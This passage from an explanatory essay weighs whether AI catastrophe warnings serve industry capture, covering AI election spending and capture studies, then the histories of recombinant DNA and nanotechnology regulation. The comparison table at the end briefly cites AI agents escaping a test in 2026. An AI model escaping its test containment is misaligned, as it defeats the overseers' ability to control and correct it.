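The draft failed to set the direction of federal policy, so it doesn't show that Anthropic captured anything. Five weeks later, members of Congress published outlines that would let states keep stronger laws. The draft's most effective critics were people who took warnings of catastrophe seriously, which gives some support to the oversight view. Warnings had helped create a group of experts who read bills closely and were willing to embarrass a company they might otherwise have supported.

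### Election spending

Developers and their investors have spent far more on elections than on registered lobbying. Much of the money goes through *super PACs*, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. That is nearly five times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024, though the donors include people outside those companies.

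Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, cites a much lower figure from the New York Times of at least $55.7 million in political spending by the top AI companies. The two numbers probably measure different things, since an investor's personal donation isn't company spending and a group can hold money it hasn't yet spent.

The money comes from three main directions:

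- Leading the Future is a super PAC whose largest backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the aim of this network as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.
- Meta pays for groups of its own, including one that works on state elections in California.
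- Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safety rules.

Unlike a lobbying report, a donation to one of these groups usually shows which side the donor favors, because the group says which candidates it supports. The Campaign Legal Center compares the strategy to that of the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on elections to fend off strict regulation.

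The results don't suggest that the industry got what it paid for. Scott Wiener won a seat in Congress with Public First Action's support. Democrats won both chambers, and the main House bills then dropped the preemption of stronger state laws that Leading the Future's backers wanted. But these outcomes are weak evidence of the money's effect. Wiener was already a well-known state senator in San Francisco, and most voters were thinking about other things. A super PAC can also succeed without winning many races if its advertisements deter legislators from introducing AI bills, and nobody can count the bills that were never introduced.

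Steinhauser's complaint about money looks more reasonable here than for lobbying, since the largest known donors mostly wanted fewer state rules. Anthropic's donation, the main exception, partly fits the oversight view, because a company that fears catastrophe paid to elect people who would regulate it. A market critic would reply that Anthropic was buying influence over the people who will write the rules, and its October draft makes that suspicion harder to dismiss.

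### What studies of capture have found

Two academic studies have looked at AI companies' influence more systematically. The earlier one, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is now mostly of historical interest. It draws on 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024, and defines regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By that definition, a law that companies wanted isn't capture if it serves the public interest.

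Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that companies would bring about weak rules or none at all, which is nearly the opposite of the barriers to entry that Stigler described. Some also worried about rules that favor certain goals at the expense of others, which is close to the diversion critics' complaint. One expert pointed to companies' attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its computing thresholds.

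The experts most often said that companies influenced policy by setting the agenda (15 of the 17 interviews) and by direct advocacy (13). They mentioned influence over academics in ten interviews and over the media in seven. Agenda-setting could include both warnings of catastrophe and campaigns about competition with China, and the counts don't distinguish between them.

Wei and colleagues' method has clear limits. They chose experts partly through referrals and convenience, and contacted nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They also showed the experts a list of possible channels of influence before asking which mattered, which may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before the fights over SB 1047 and SB 53, so the experts were partly guessing about a kind of law that no state had yet passed.

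The more recent study, by Birhane and colleagues, sorts the ways companies influence regulation into 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and political donations to the "revolving door" between government and industry. The researchers built the list from earlier studies, news reports and ten months of weekly expert meetings, then tested it on 100 news articles.

They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 articles, but the number depends heavily on which articles they read. The first 25 came from a collection that experts had already shared because the articles seemed relevant to capture. They chose the other 75 more systematically, from Reuters' coverage of the periods around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second, and the revolving door in 24% and 5%. Neither lobbying figure measures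 how common lobbying is, since companies do most of it where reporters can't see it.

The categories are also hard to apply. Two researchers read each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 and had none in common for 35. They then agreed on final labels through discussion, which is a reasonable way to correct mistakes, but another team might have chosen different ones. The list also counts breaking existing laws as a form of capture, though a company can ignore copyright law without influencing any regulator.

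The researchers grouped the arguments that accompany capture into 11 types, and none of them is a warning of catastrophe. This is the most useful result for judging whether warnings protect developers. Such warnings could easily have appeared, since one of the periods studied included the British AI Safety Summit of 2023, where extinction was a major topic.

The absence of these warnings doesn't rule out that some companies use fear as a tactic. The Reuters articles end in March 2025, before any state had enacted a law on frontier models and before developers' warnings became as frequent as they are now. The coders might also have recorded some warnings under "hyping technologies", one of the 27 mechanisms, rather than as a separate argument. Birhane and colleagues also say that their results can't show whether any of these mechanisms changed a law. Showing that would require comparing what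 companies asked for with successive drafts of a bill, and for most bills only the companies and a few legislative staff have both.

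## Genetic engineering: warnings, self-regulation and later liability

We can learn much more about what people wanted from older laws, because the letters and drafts behind them are often in public archives. In the 1970s, biologists warned that their own genetic engineering experiments might start an epidemic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, published 4,015 pages of records on the dispute, according to *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* by Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time.

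To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts DNA from one organism and joins it to DNA from another. When bacteria take in the joined DNA, they copy it each time they divide and can make the protein it codes for. Drug companies came to produce human insulin this way.

### The moratorium and Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A younger biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned to object that the hybrid might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other scientists and then postponed that part of the work (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

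Three years later Berg led a committee that asked scientists worldwide to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every scientist observed the moratorium.

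No leading AI laboratory paused after the open letter of March 2023, but Berg's committee had asked for much less. Few laboratories could do the experiments it wanted paused, many of them depended on the same public funders, and nobody yet had a product to sell. Several committee members were also giving up some of their own work.

The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment, ranging from laboratory coats and no eating at the bench to airlocks and a shower on the way out. For riskier work, they also wanted weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. Some experiments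 still had to wait, including any that used DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

On the last evening, a law professor told the scientists about negligence and strict liability, and suggested that the secretary of labor might get the final say over their experiments. Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. The next day they approved the statement with four or five votes against. So the fear of answering to outsiders helped produce the agreement, much as diversion critics would expect, although the precautions could still be good.

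### Whom the guidelines bound

In June 1976 the NIH turned the Asilomar proposals into detailed guidelines. NIH (1976) announced that the guidelines would apply to its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. Other federal research agencies soon agreed to adopt the guidelines for the work they supported.

The sanction was the loss of a grant, which the NIH imposed on Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, after he put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval. Losing a grant could be worse than a fine for a university scientist, but a company that used its own money had no grant to lose. On the five-step scale, the NIH could order grantees to change what they did (step 4), while a company's compliance was a voluntary promise (step 1). Scheffler (2025) reports in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that commercial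 work soon made up at least 95% of all use of the technique.

### Cambridge makes its own rules

On 8 June 1976 the Boston Phoenix ran a cover story about a laboratory Harvard wanted to build for fairly risky recombinant DNA work. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called public hearings. He had been picking fights with Harvard for years, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for a car park. In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

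The council also appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, doctors, a former mayor and Sheldon Krimsky, who later wrote a history of the controversy. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25 before finding unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

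The council passed those rules by 9 votes to 0 in February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies. It banned experiments that needed the highest containment, and required each institution's safety committee to include a member of the public with no ties to it. A city committee could inspect laboratories. The fine for breaking the rules was $200 a day, a small sum for Harvard, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

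This is good evidence for the oversight view, since a warning that began among scientists led within three years to inspections and the power to shut down laboratories. But the little-effect view also explains part of it, because Vellucci attached the issue to an existing quarrel with the universities, much as Leicht says politicians do with AI.

David Baltimore, who had signed Berg's letter and helped organise Asilomar, complained that the ordinance forbade work the NIH allowed, and told his university, "We need to be cloning now." Scheffler reports that Biogen, a new biotechnology firm, wanted a laboratory near Harvard and MIT in 1980, and that its enquiry revealed the city had accidentally repealed its own rules two years earlier. Biogen could have kept quiet and started work, but it negotiated a replacement and accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees. It refused a full permit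 review every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building that the city could then have closed.

Another start-up, the Genetics Institute, had tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to a meeting, and the city considered banning the research. The company gave up on the site and moved into Cambridge in 1982. Lenders also liked borrowers to have city approval. By the 1990s the industry's trade group was offering towns a model ordinance, and 90 communities in the Boston area had rules by 2024.

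A market critic could fairly call this regulatory capture, because companies helped write the rules they worked under. But these companies were start-ups, which strict safety rules are supposed to drive out of business. The rules may not have contributed much to the industry's growth, since California firms that moved to more lenient towns also prospered.

### Why the federal bills failed

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy in private. His bill to create a commission to study such research passed the Senate in May 1976 but died in the House. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, count 14 further bills by the end of 1978, while Fredrickson counts 12. These bills proposed penalties of up to a $50,000 fine and prison. In 1977, the Environmental Law Reporter wrote that there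 was nearly a consensus that some federal law would come.

Kennedy's main bill, S. 1217, began in April 1977 as a Carter administration proposal to extend the NIH guidelines to everybody. Kennedy's rewrite would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. It would also have let states and cities keep stricter rules.

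Scientists lobbied hard against Kennedy's bill. *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* (Fields) reported that they objected to the bureaucracy and to giving non-biologists so much control. Stanford University Medical Center (1977) warned Kennedy in a letter that without federal preemption every town would reopen the debate about what was safe. Some of the opponents had first raised the alarm themselves, but according to Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, new findings had convinced them that they could do the research safely. Kennedy withdrew his support for the bill that September.

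In the House, universities fought mainly over preemption. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard stopped supporting a bill when an amendment weakened its override of local rules. Committee chairman Harley Staggers then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new one. Congressional staff found procedural mistakes in Harvard's draft, and Congressman Paul Rogers wrote a version that restored the override. Harvard's request was as clear as any in Anthropic's leaked bill.

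The last serious attempt was a modest two-year bill in 1978. *The Recombinant DNA Act*, Zimmerman's paper for the House subcommittee handling the bill, explains that it would have applied the NIH's safety guidelines to companies, with inspections, court orders and a $5,000 civil fine. This bill also failed, even though Fredrickson endorsed it and, according to Zimmerman, Congress, the White House, the NIH and most scientists had always agreed that the guidelines should cover industry.

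Zimmerman blamed the earlier failures on scientists who misunderstood administrative law and on the many procedural amendments. Someone working on the bills might be expected to say this, but Fredrickson, who was friendlier with the scientists, also describes legislators losing enthusiasm as the lobbying grew. Spivak and colleagues suggest that the technology's obvious promise mattered too, since scientists used it to make human insulin in 1978.

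Supporters had also weakened the bills by justifying them with warnings of an epidemic, because each reassuring finding then made the bills seem less necessary. Kennedy's other reason, that the public should have a say in research it pays for, did not depend on the level of danger, but it persuaded fewer of his colleagues. Laws on catastrophic AI risk could lose support in the same way after a few years without a serious incident.

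### The new evidence, and what containment left out

Scientists had a respectable reason for changing their minds. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met other biologists at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could cause an epidemic. Laboratories had been growing K-12 since the 1920s, and it had become bad at living in people. The specialists concluded that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to make it cause an epidemic. Fredrickson admits that the people who wrote the first guidelines should have consulted such experts earlier.

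The NIH also ran an experiment in which researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria. Opponents sued to stop the study, although it was meant to measure the risk they were worried about. They lost, and the results were largely reassuring. Revised guidelines took effect in January 1979, exempting many experiments and relaxing the precautions for others.

In *Molecular Politics*, a comparison of British and American policy, the historian Susan Wright argues that the scientists claimed too much. The Falmouth meeting agreed only about the risk of K-12 starting an epidemic. The strain might still make a laboratory worker ill or pass its new genes to hardier bacteria, and scientists who quoted the finding to Congress often left out these other risks. This is a fair criticism of how they used the evidence in 1977, even though the feared epidemics have not happened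 since.

Wright's larger argument is that the organisers of Asilomar, by treating genetic engineering as a problem of containment, left out its military uses and the question of who should control the technology and for what purposes. Krimsky's *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) similarly treats the line between technical and social questions as part of the struggle over who would decide. The organisers excluded weapons deliberately. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that they knew many participants were worried about biological warfare, but feared that discussing it would cause alarm. They said that the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons already covered it. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty but was secretly building an enormous weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering.

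Asilomar did keep social questions off the agenda, which gives diversion critics some support. But it also excluded the deliberate use of engineered germs in war, a catastrophic risk. The organisers could reply that a meeting of three and a half days had to leave most things out, and that biologists could not have policed the Soviet army. That explains the meeting's agenda better than it explains why later policy kept to the same subject. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the belief that scientists should govern themselves, more than any rule they wrote.

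### From the laboratory to the field

The 1976 guidelines had prohibited scientists from releasing engineered organisms outdoors. In 1983 the NIH approved an exception for researchers at Berkeley, who wanted to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to make frost less likely to form. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group led by Jeremy Rifkin, sued.

In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), a federal appeals court kept the experiment on hold because the NIH had barely considered whether the bacteria would spread, but it lifted a lower court's wider ban on approving such releases. The group won under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of what they approve. An older general law thus provided a check that Congress's failed bills had not. However, the law made the NIH answerable, and it would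 not have covered a company that did not need federal approval.

In June 1986 the Reagan administration published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which relied on existing laws and created no new legal powers. The Food and Drug Administration would handle food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture crops, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pesticides and some microbes. Those laws applied to companies, so the gap that the NIH guidelines had left became much smaller. But Fredrickson notes that by 1990 the EPA was refusing to attend meetings of the committee that was supposed to coordinate the agencies.

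Monsanto, the chemical company that became the leading seller of engineered seeds, seems to have wanted regulation. The New York Times reported in 2001 that four of its executives visited Vice President George H. W. Bush in late 1986 and asked for rules, hoping to reassure the public. The framework was already in place by then, so the meeting can't have caused it. According to the same report, Monsanto's later managers wanted to move quickly instead, and the company again got much of what it wanted. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration decided that most engineered foods needed no special approval and made consultation with the agency voluntary.

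This is one of the better historical examples for people who suspect AI companies of capture, because a leading firm had influence over its regulators both when it wanted rules and when it didn't. It only partly fits the market critics' account, in which the leader keeps asking for heavy rules. The cost of approval is better evidence for these critics. A 2011 survey for the industry group CropLife International put the average cost of bringing an engineered crop trait to market at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulatory work. A company like Monsanto could afford this far more easily than a university or a small seed firm. The figures come from large companies with an interest in lighter rules, but even half that sum would deter most small firms.

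European governments went further. Two directives of 1990 covered work with engineered organisms in laboratories and factories, and their release into the environment. Anyone who wanted to release one, including a private company, first had to assess the risks and get official consent (step 4). From 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new engineered crops, and in 2001 it replaced the release directive with a stricter one. The early warnings helped put these rules in place, but European mistrust of food regulators after mad cow disease probably did more to stop approvals.

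### StarLink and LibertyLink

The largest payments came from two accidents with crops.

| Settlement | Who received the money | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| StarLink maize, 2002 | Consumers, much of it as discount coupons | $9 million |
| StarLink maize, 2003 | Farmers who had not grown it | $110 million |
| LibertyLink rice, 2011 | About 11,000 rice farmers | $750 million |

StarLink was a maize that made its own insecticide. The EPA had allowed it only in animal feed, because the agency could not rule out that the insecticide would cause allergies in people. In September 2000 campaigners found traces in taco shells, and food companies recalled hundreds of products. Government scientists tested people who said the maize had made them ill and found no sign of an allergy to it. The economists Colin Carter and Aaron Smith later estimated that the contamination lowered American maize prices by about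 7% for at least a year.

Courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, but in 2002 a federal judge let many of the farmers' claims against StarLink's maker, Aventis, proceed because mixing or stray pollen had physically contaminated their crops. The company settled with them the following year.

Bayer bought Aventis's crop business in 2002, including an experimental rice that tolerated the weedkiller Liberty. In August 2006 the Department of Agriculture announced that traces of the rice had been found in the ordinary American crop, although nobody had approved it for sale. Japan stopped buying American long-grain rice, the EU demanded tests, and prices fell. The department never established how the rice had escaped and took no action against Bayer. It approved the rice as safe that November. Bayer still agreed to pay farmers $750 million, an average of about $68,000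 each. The total was 150,000 times the civil fine in the 1978 bill.

The farmers had lost sales and could blame a company that had failed to keep its seed separate. They did not have to show that engineered rice was dangerous. Like Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, the payments had nothing to do with catastrophe.

But a trace of harmless rice cost farmers money only because regulators had not approved it and foreign buyers would not take it. Without approval rules, much of the contamination would have passed as a normal impurity in a bulk crop. The settlements were mostly due to lost sales, but the scientists who warned of epidemics in 1974 deserve a small, indirect share of the credit because they helped create the approval rules and probably some of the buyers' unease.

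## Nanotechnology: from self-replicating machines to chemical safety rules

The scientists at Asilomar were worried about organisms they could already make, whereas the most famous warning about nanotechnology concerned self-replicating machines that nobody knew how to build and nobody has built since. Governments eventually regulated nanotechnology, but their rules cover ingredients in products such as sunscreen and odour-resistant socks.

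Nanotechnology means working with matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, as Fisher and Mahajan (2006) explain in *Contradictory intent*. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. Materials can behave differently at this size. Titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint, looks clear in sunscreen if the particles are small enough. People also use the word "nanotechnology" for the much more ambitious idea of having tiny machines build things molecule by molecule.

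### Grey goo

That idea comes mostly from *Engines of Creation* (1986) by Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT. Drexler imagined "assemblers" that could make almost anything, including more assemblers. They would need to copy themselves because one alone would be far too slow to be useful.

Copying also makes these machines frightening. In Drexler's example, each machine builds a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds, so the population doubles 36 times in ten hours and one machine becomes about 69 billion. If the machines never ran out of material or energy, they would outweigh the Earth within two days. In a passage quoted in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People call this the grey goo scenario.

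The doubling calculation leaves out limits that real machines would face. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, calculates that replicators would give off a lot of heat as they consumed the biosphere. Any that worked slowly enough to avoid quick detection would need about 20 months to finish, which might leave time to stop them.

Drexler thought people could manage the danger. In 2000 the Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded, published voluntary guidelines in which it told developers not to build replicators that could survive in the wild. It cited the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA as a precedent. The guidelines did not restrain anyone, because no one could build a replicator.

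### Bill Joy's essay

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology were more dangerous than earlier weapons because they could copy themselves. He thought this copying was impossible to control, and proposed that scientists give up some lines of research altogether, which he called "relinquishment".

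Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late*, counted 183 mentions of nanotechnology in the popular press in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. They think Joy's essay was one of the main causes of the increase. But the US government launched a large research programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, in the same year as the essay, and universities were promoting their work to get a share of the money. Michael Crichton's 2002 thriller *Prey*, about a swarm of killer nanomachines, presumably added to the coverage too.

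As with the AI pause letter, researchers did not stop. Federal spending on nanotechnology rose from $270 million in 2000 to $960 million in 2004.

### The argument over assemblers

Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. To control a chemical reaction, he wrote, a machine would have to hold about a dozen atoms at once. Its "fingers" would be too fat to fit in the space, and the atoms would stick to them. The Foresight Institute, which was on Drexler's side, accuses Smalley of trying to protect government funding from the fears that Joy had stirred up.

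The two men debated in a trade magazine, in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (December 2003). Drexler replied that assemblers wouldn't need fingers, since enzymes in living cells already build complicated molecules without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make things like steel or silicon chips. Drexler said the machines would use a different chemistry, without water, but couldn't point to a working example. Smalley finished by accusing Drexler's circle of having "scared our children".

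Although the debate left open whether assemblers could work, Kaplan and Radin (2011) argue in *Bounding an emerging technology* that it helped determine who could speak for nanotechnology. They call this *boundary work*, the effort to draw a line between proper science and everything else. Drexler and Smalley both did it, and so did the editors, who turned unclear technical questions into a fight between two irreconcilable camps. Kaplan and Radin think this influenced policy and research agendas.

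Bennett and Sarewitz suggest that scientists rejected the possibility of runaway replicators because accepting it would have created a strong case for giving up some research, which they found unthinkable. They admit that they are speculating, and Smalley's objections may have been sincere. Either way, within a few years the scenario had dropped out of most mainstream discussion.

Drexler soon retreated from part of the warning. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) describes a paper in which he concluded that molecular manufacturing didn't need self-replicating machines. Runaway replicators remained physically possible, but someone would have to go to great trouble to build them.

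### The Royal Society changes the subject

In Britain, Prince Charles called for caution about nanotechnology in 2003, and newspapers reported this as a fear of grey goo, though he later said he had never used the phrase. In June 2003 the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Their report, published in July 2004, dealt with self-replicating machines in an annex and found no evidence that anyone could make them in the foreseeable future.

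The main report was about particles that factories were already producing. The two academies recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals even if the same substance was already sold in larger pieces. They also wanted ingredient labels, independent safety reviews for consumer products, and a ban on deliberately releasing loose nanoparticles into the environment until scientists knew more.

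They had some evidence for these worries. Carbon nanotubes, tiny, strong cylinders, had damaged the lungs of rats and mice. Doctors also knew from asbestos and air pollution that small fibres and particles could kill people. In 2008, researchers in Edinburgh found that long nanotubes injected into mice caused the same kind of inflammation as asbestos. There was also at least one false alarm. In 2006, about 100 Germans had trouble breathing after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, which turned out to contain no nanoparticles.

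Publicity about grey goo may have made the British inquiry more likely, but the inquiry based its recommendations on concerns about toxicity. This is awkward for critics who say that warnings of catastrophe divert attention from ordinary dangers, because here a far-fetched warning may have led officials to one.

### What Congress asked for

In 2003, the US Congress passed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. The EPA was to get $24.8 million of this, or 0.7%. The act required nothing of companies that made or sold nanomaterials.

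The catastrophe warnings influenced the legislation. Congress ordered a one-time study of responsible development that covered "self-replicating nanoscale machines" and their release into nature. It also told officials to consider the possible use of nanotechnology in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". According to Bennett and Sarewitz, that clause reflected the concerns of a single member of Congress. Fisher and Mahajan note that it could be read generously as a sensible precaution or cynically as an empty concession to public fears. They also report that a House committee voted down an amendment to reserve 5% of the money for research on ethics and society.

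An earlier version of the bill called for a study of whether Drexler's idea of molecular manufacturing was feasible. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, reports that the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study. The final act instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. The Alliance's president compared Drexler's supporters to drunks who think bugs are crawling under their skin.

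The companies selling nanomaterials saw talk of catastrophe as a threat to their funding and reputation, and tried to get it out of the law. Critics accuse AI companies of doing the reverse.

### Sixteen companies by the deadline

After two and a half years of consultation, the EPA launched a voluntary reporting programme in January 2008. It asked companies to submit what they already knew about their nanomaterials and invited them to help pay for new safety tests. Staff contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) gives the results.

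| | By the July 2008 deadline | By 8 December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and trade associations that reported | 16 | 29 |
| Nanomaterials they reported | 91 | 123 |
| Companies willing to take part in new testing | 1 | 4 |

The EPA estimated that companies had failed to report about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market. Many of the reports it received omitted data on exposure or toxicity, the information it most needed. A similar British scheme had received only 11 submissions since September 2006. The EPA still called its programme successful, though it conceded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test" their materials. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) was more critical.

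Volunteering information could also get a company into trouble. Technology Law Source (2009) points out that 18 of the reported materials might have counted as new chemicals, which companies must declare to the EPA before making them. A company that had kept quiet would have avoided the question. Voluntary AI incident reporting could have the same problem, since the most candid developers give investigators the most information.

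The existing chemicals law, passed in 1976, did more. From January 2005 to late 2008, the EPA reviewed more than 50 notices for new nanoscale chemicals. Where it saw a risk, it could limit uses, demand respirators and gloves, or require tests (step 4 on the accountability scale). But the law treated two substances with the same molecular identity as one chemical, regardless of particle size, so a nanoscale version of a familiar compound often did not count as new, although carbon nanotubes did.

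### The rules that followed

| Rule | What companies must do | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, California, ordinance (2006) | Tell the city what they know about the toxicity of their nanoparticles and how they will handle them safely | 2 |
| EU cosmetics regulation (adopted 2009, applied from 2013) | Put "(nano)" after the ingredient's name and, for many products, notify the European Commission six months before sale | 2, or 4 if the Commission restricts the ingredient |
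| US reporting rule (2017) | Report production, uses, exposure and any existing safety data | 2 |
| EU chemical registration rules for nanomaterials (from 2020) | Describe the nanoscale forms of a chemical and assess their safety, if they make or import at least a tonne a year | 3 and 4 |

Concern about toxicity explains all four rules much better than fear of grey goo does. Each covers what a substance is, who might breathe, swallow or touch it, and what it does to them, but not whether it can copy itself. The cosmetics rule also gives shoppers information, which some people would want even about a harmless ingredient.

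Berkeley's ordinance seems to have been the first of its kind in the country. Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had quickly regulated recombinant DNA, considered a similar ordinance. In 2008 its advisers recommended against one and suggested that officials start by finding out who was using nanomaterials in the city.

The federal reporting rule came eight years after the EPA's disappointing interim report, which had said the agency would consider compulsory reporting. Even then, the rule didn't require companies to run new tests, and it exempted those with sales below $11 million a year. It offers little support for the market critics' claim that warnings of catastrophe produce rules that crush small firms.

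European rules have gone further. A company can't legally sell a chemical it was required to register but didn't, and the EU's chemicals agency can check registrations and ask for more tests. The EU set up this system for chemicals in general and later adapted it to nanomaterials.

### Nanosilver in court

Silver kills bacteria, and very small silver particles, called nanosilver, can do so in new ways. Manufacturers wanted to add nanosilver to clothes, mops, toilet seats and many other products. American law treats a germ-killing additive as a pesticide, so they needed the EPA's approval. In 2009 the agency's scientific advisers said nanosilver might have different hazards from ordinary silver and advised the EPA to treat it differently.

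The EPA temporarily approved a product called AGS-20 in December 2011, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. The EPA's own rule required it to identify a health concern if the dose that seemed safe in animals was no more than 1,000 times the expected human dose. For some coated textiles, which toddlers might chew, the ratio was exactly 1,000, but the EPA had found no concern. In 2013 a federal appeals court cancelled part of the approval because the agency had not followed its rule.

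A company called Nanosilva waited about six years for temporary approval of a second product and lost it two years later. The EPA had argued that the product was in the public interest because it used and released less silver than existing additives. Judge Melloy (2017), in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, accepted both points, but found no evidence that manufacturers would switch from ordinary silver to Nanosilva's product, or that they wouldn't add it to products that previously contained no silver.

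Suppose manufacturers use 10 tonnes of ordinary silver a year and Nanosilva's product does the same job with a tenth as much. If everyone switches, the total falls to 1 tonne. If nobody switches but other manufacturers put 2 tonnes of nanosilver into new products, the total rises to 12 tonnes. The EPA had simply assumed something like the first outcome.

The court overturned the approval because the EPA hadn't supported one of the findings the law required. A law firm's note, *Ninth Circuit Invalidates Nanosilver Conditional Pesticide Registration* (2017), says this was apparently the first time a court had overturned a temporary pesticide approval on that ground. The court did not find that nanosilver was dangerous, and it accepted the EPA's estimate that the nanosilver in plastics would have to be at least 5 times as toxic as ordinary silver to raise concern, and at least 19 times in textiles.

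These cases are a good example of accountability before anyone gets hurt. The court's reasoning did not involve grey goo. The cases depended on a pesticide law much older than nanosilver products, and on campaign groups with the money to sue.

There seems to have been no big settlement over injuries from nanomaterials. One of the few payments came in 2008, when the EPA fined a California company $208,000 over computer mice and keyboards with a nanoparticle coating. The company had advertised that the coating killed germs without registering it as a pesticide or proving that it worked.

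### Did grey goo distract anyone?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the diversion argument about nanotechnology long before it became common in debates about AI. According to *From Nano to Quantum*, he argued that speculative ethics wasted effort that people could have spent on less exciting developments already under way.

The rules themselves only weakly support this claim. They came slowly, but officials mainly lacked safety data on products such as sunscreen, which companies were reluctant to supply. Worries about replicators probably didn't cause that shortage. Distraction would more likely show up in research funding, but neither kind of worry received much. Bennett and Sarewitz estimate that work on the social implications of nanotechnology received less than 0.4% of federal nanotechnology funding in its first four years.

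The evidence best fits the view that the warnings had little effect. Regulators would probably have asked about nanoparticles even if Drexler had never written about replicators, because they had asbestos as a precedent. The warnings may have sped up the first official inquiries, but they contributed little to the duties that followed.

### How the three technologies compare

| | AI | Genetic engineering | Nanotechnology |
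|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the warning | Independent researchers, campaigners and developers | Biologists who did the research | Drexler, who promoted the technology, and Joy, a computer scientist |
| Did large firms already sell the product? | Yes | No | They sold simple nanomaterials by 2000, but nobody had an assembler |
| Did the feared harm have precursors? | Yes, such as AI agents escaping a test in 2026 | Natural epidemics and laboratory infections, but none from engineered organisms | None for grey goo, but asbestos and air pollution for toxicity |
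| Voluntary measures that came first | Company safety promises | A research moratorium | The Foresight guidelines, then British and American reporting schemes |
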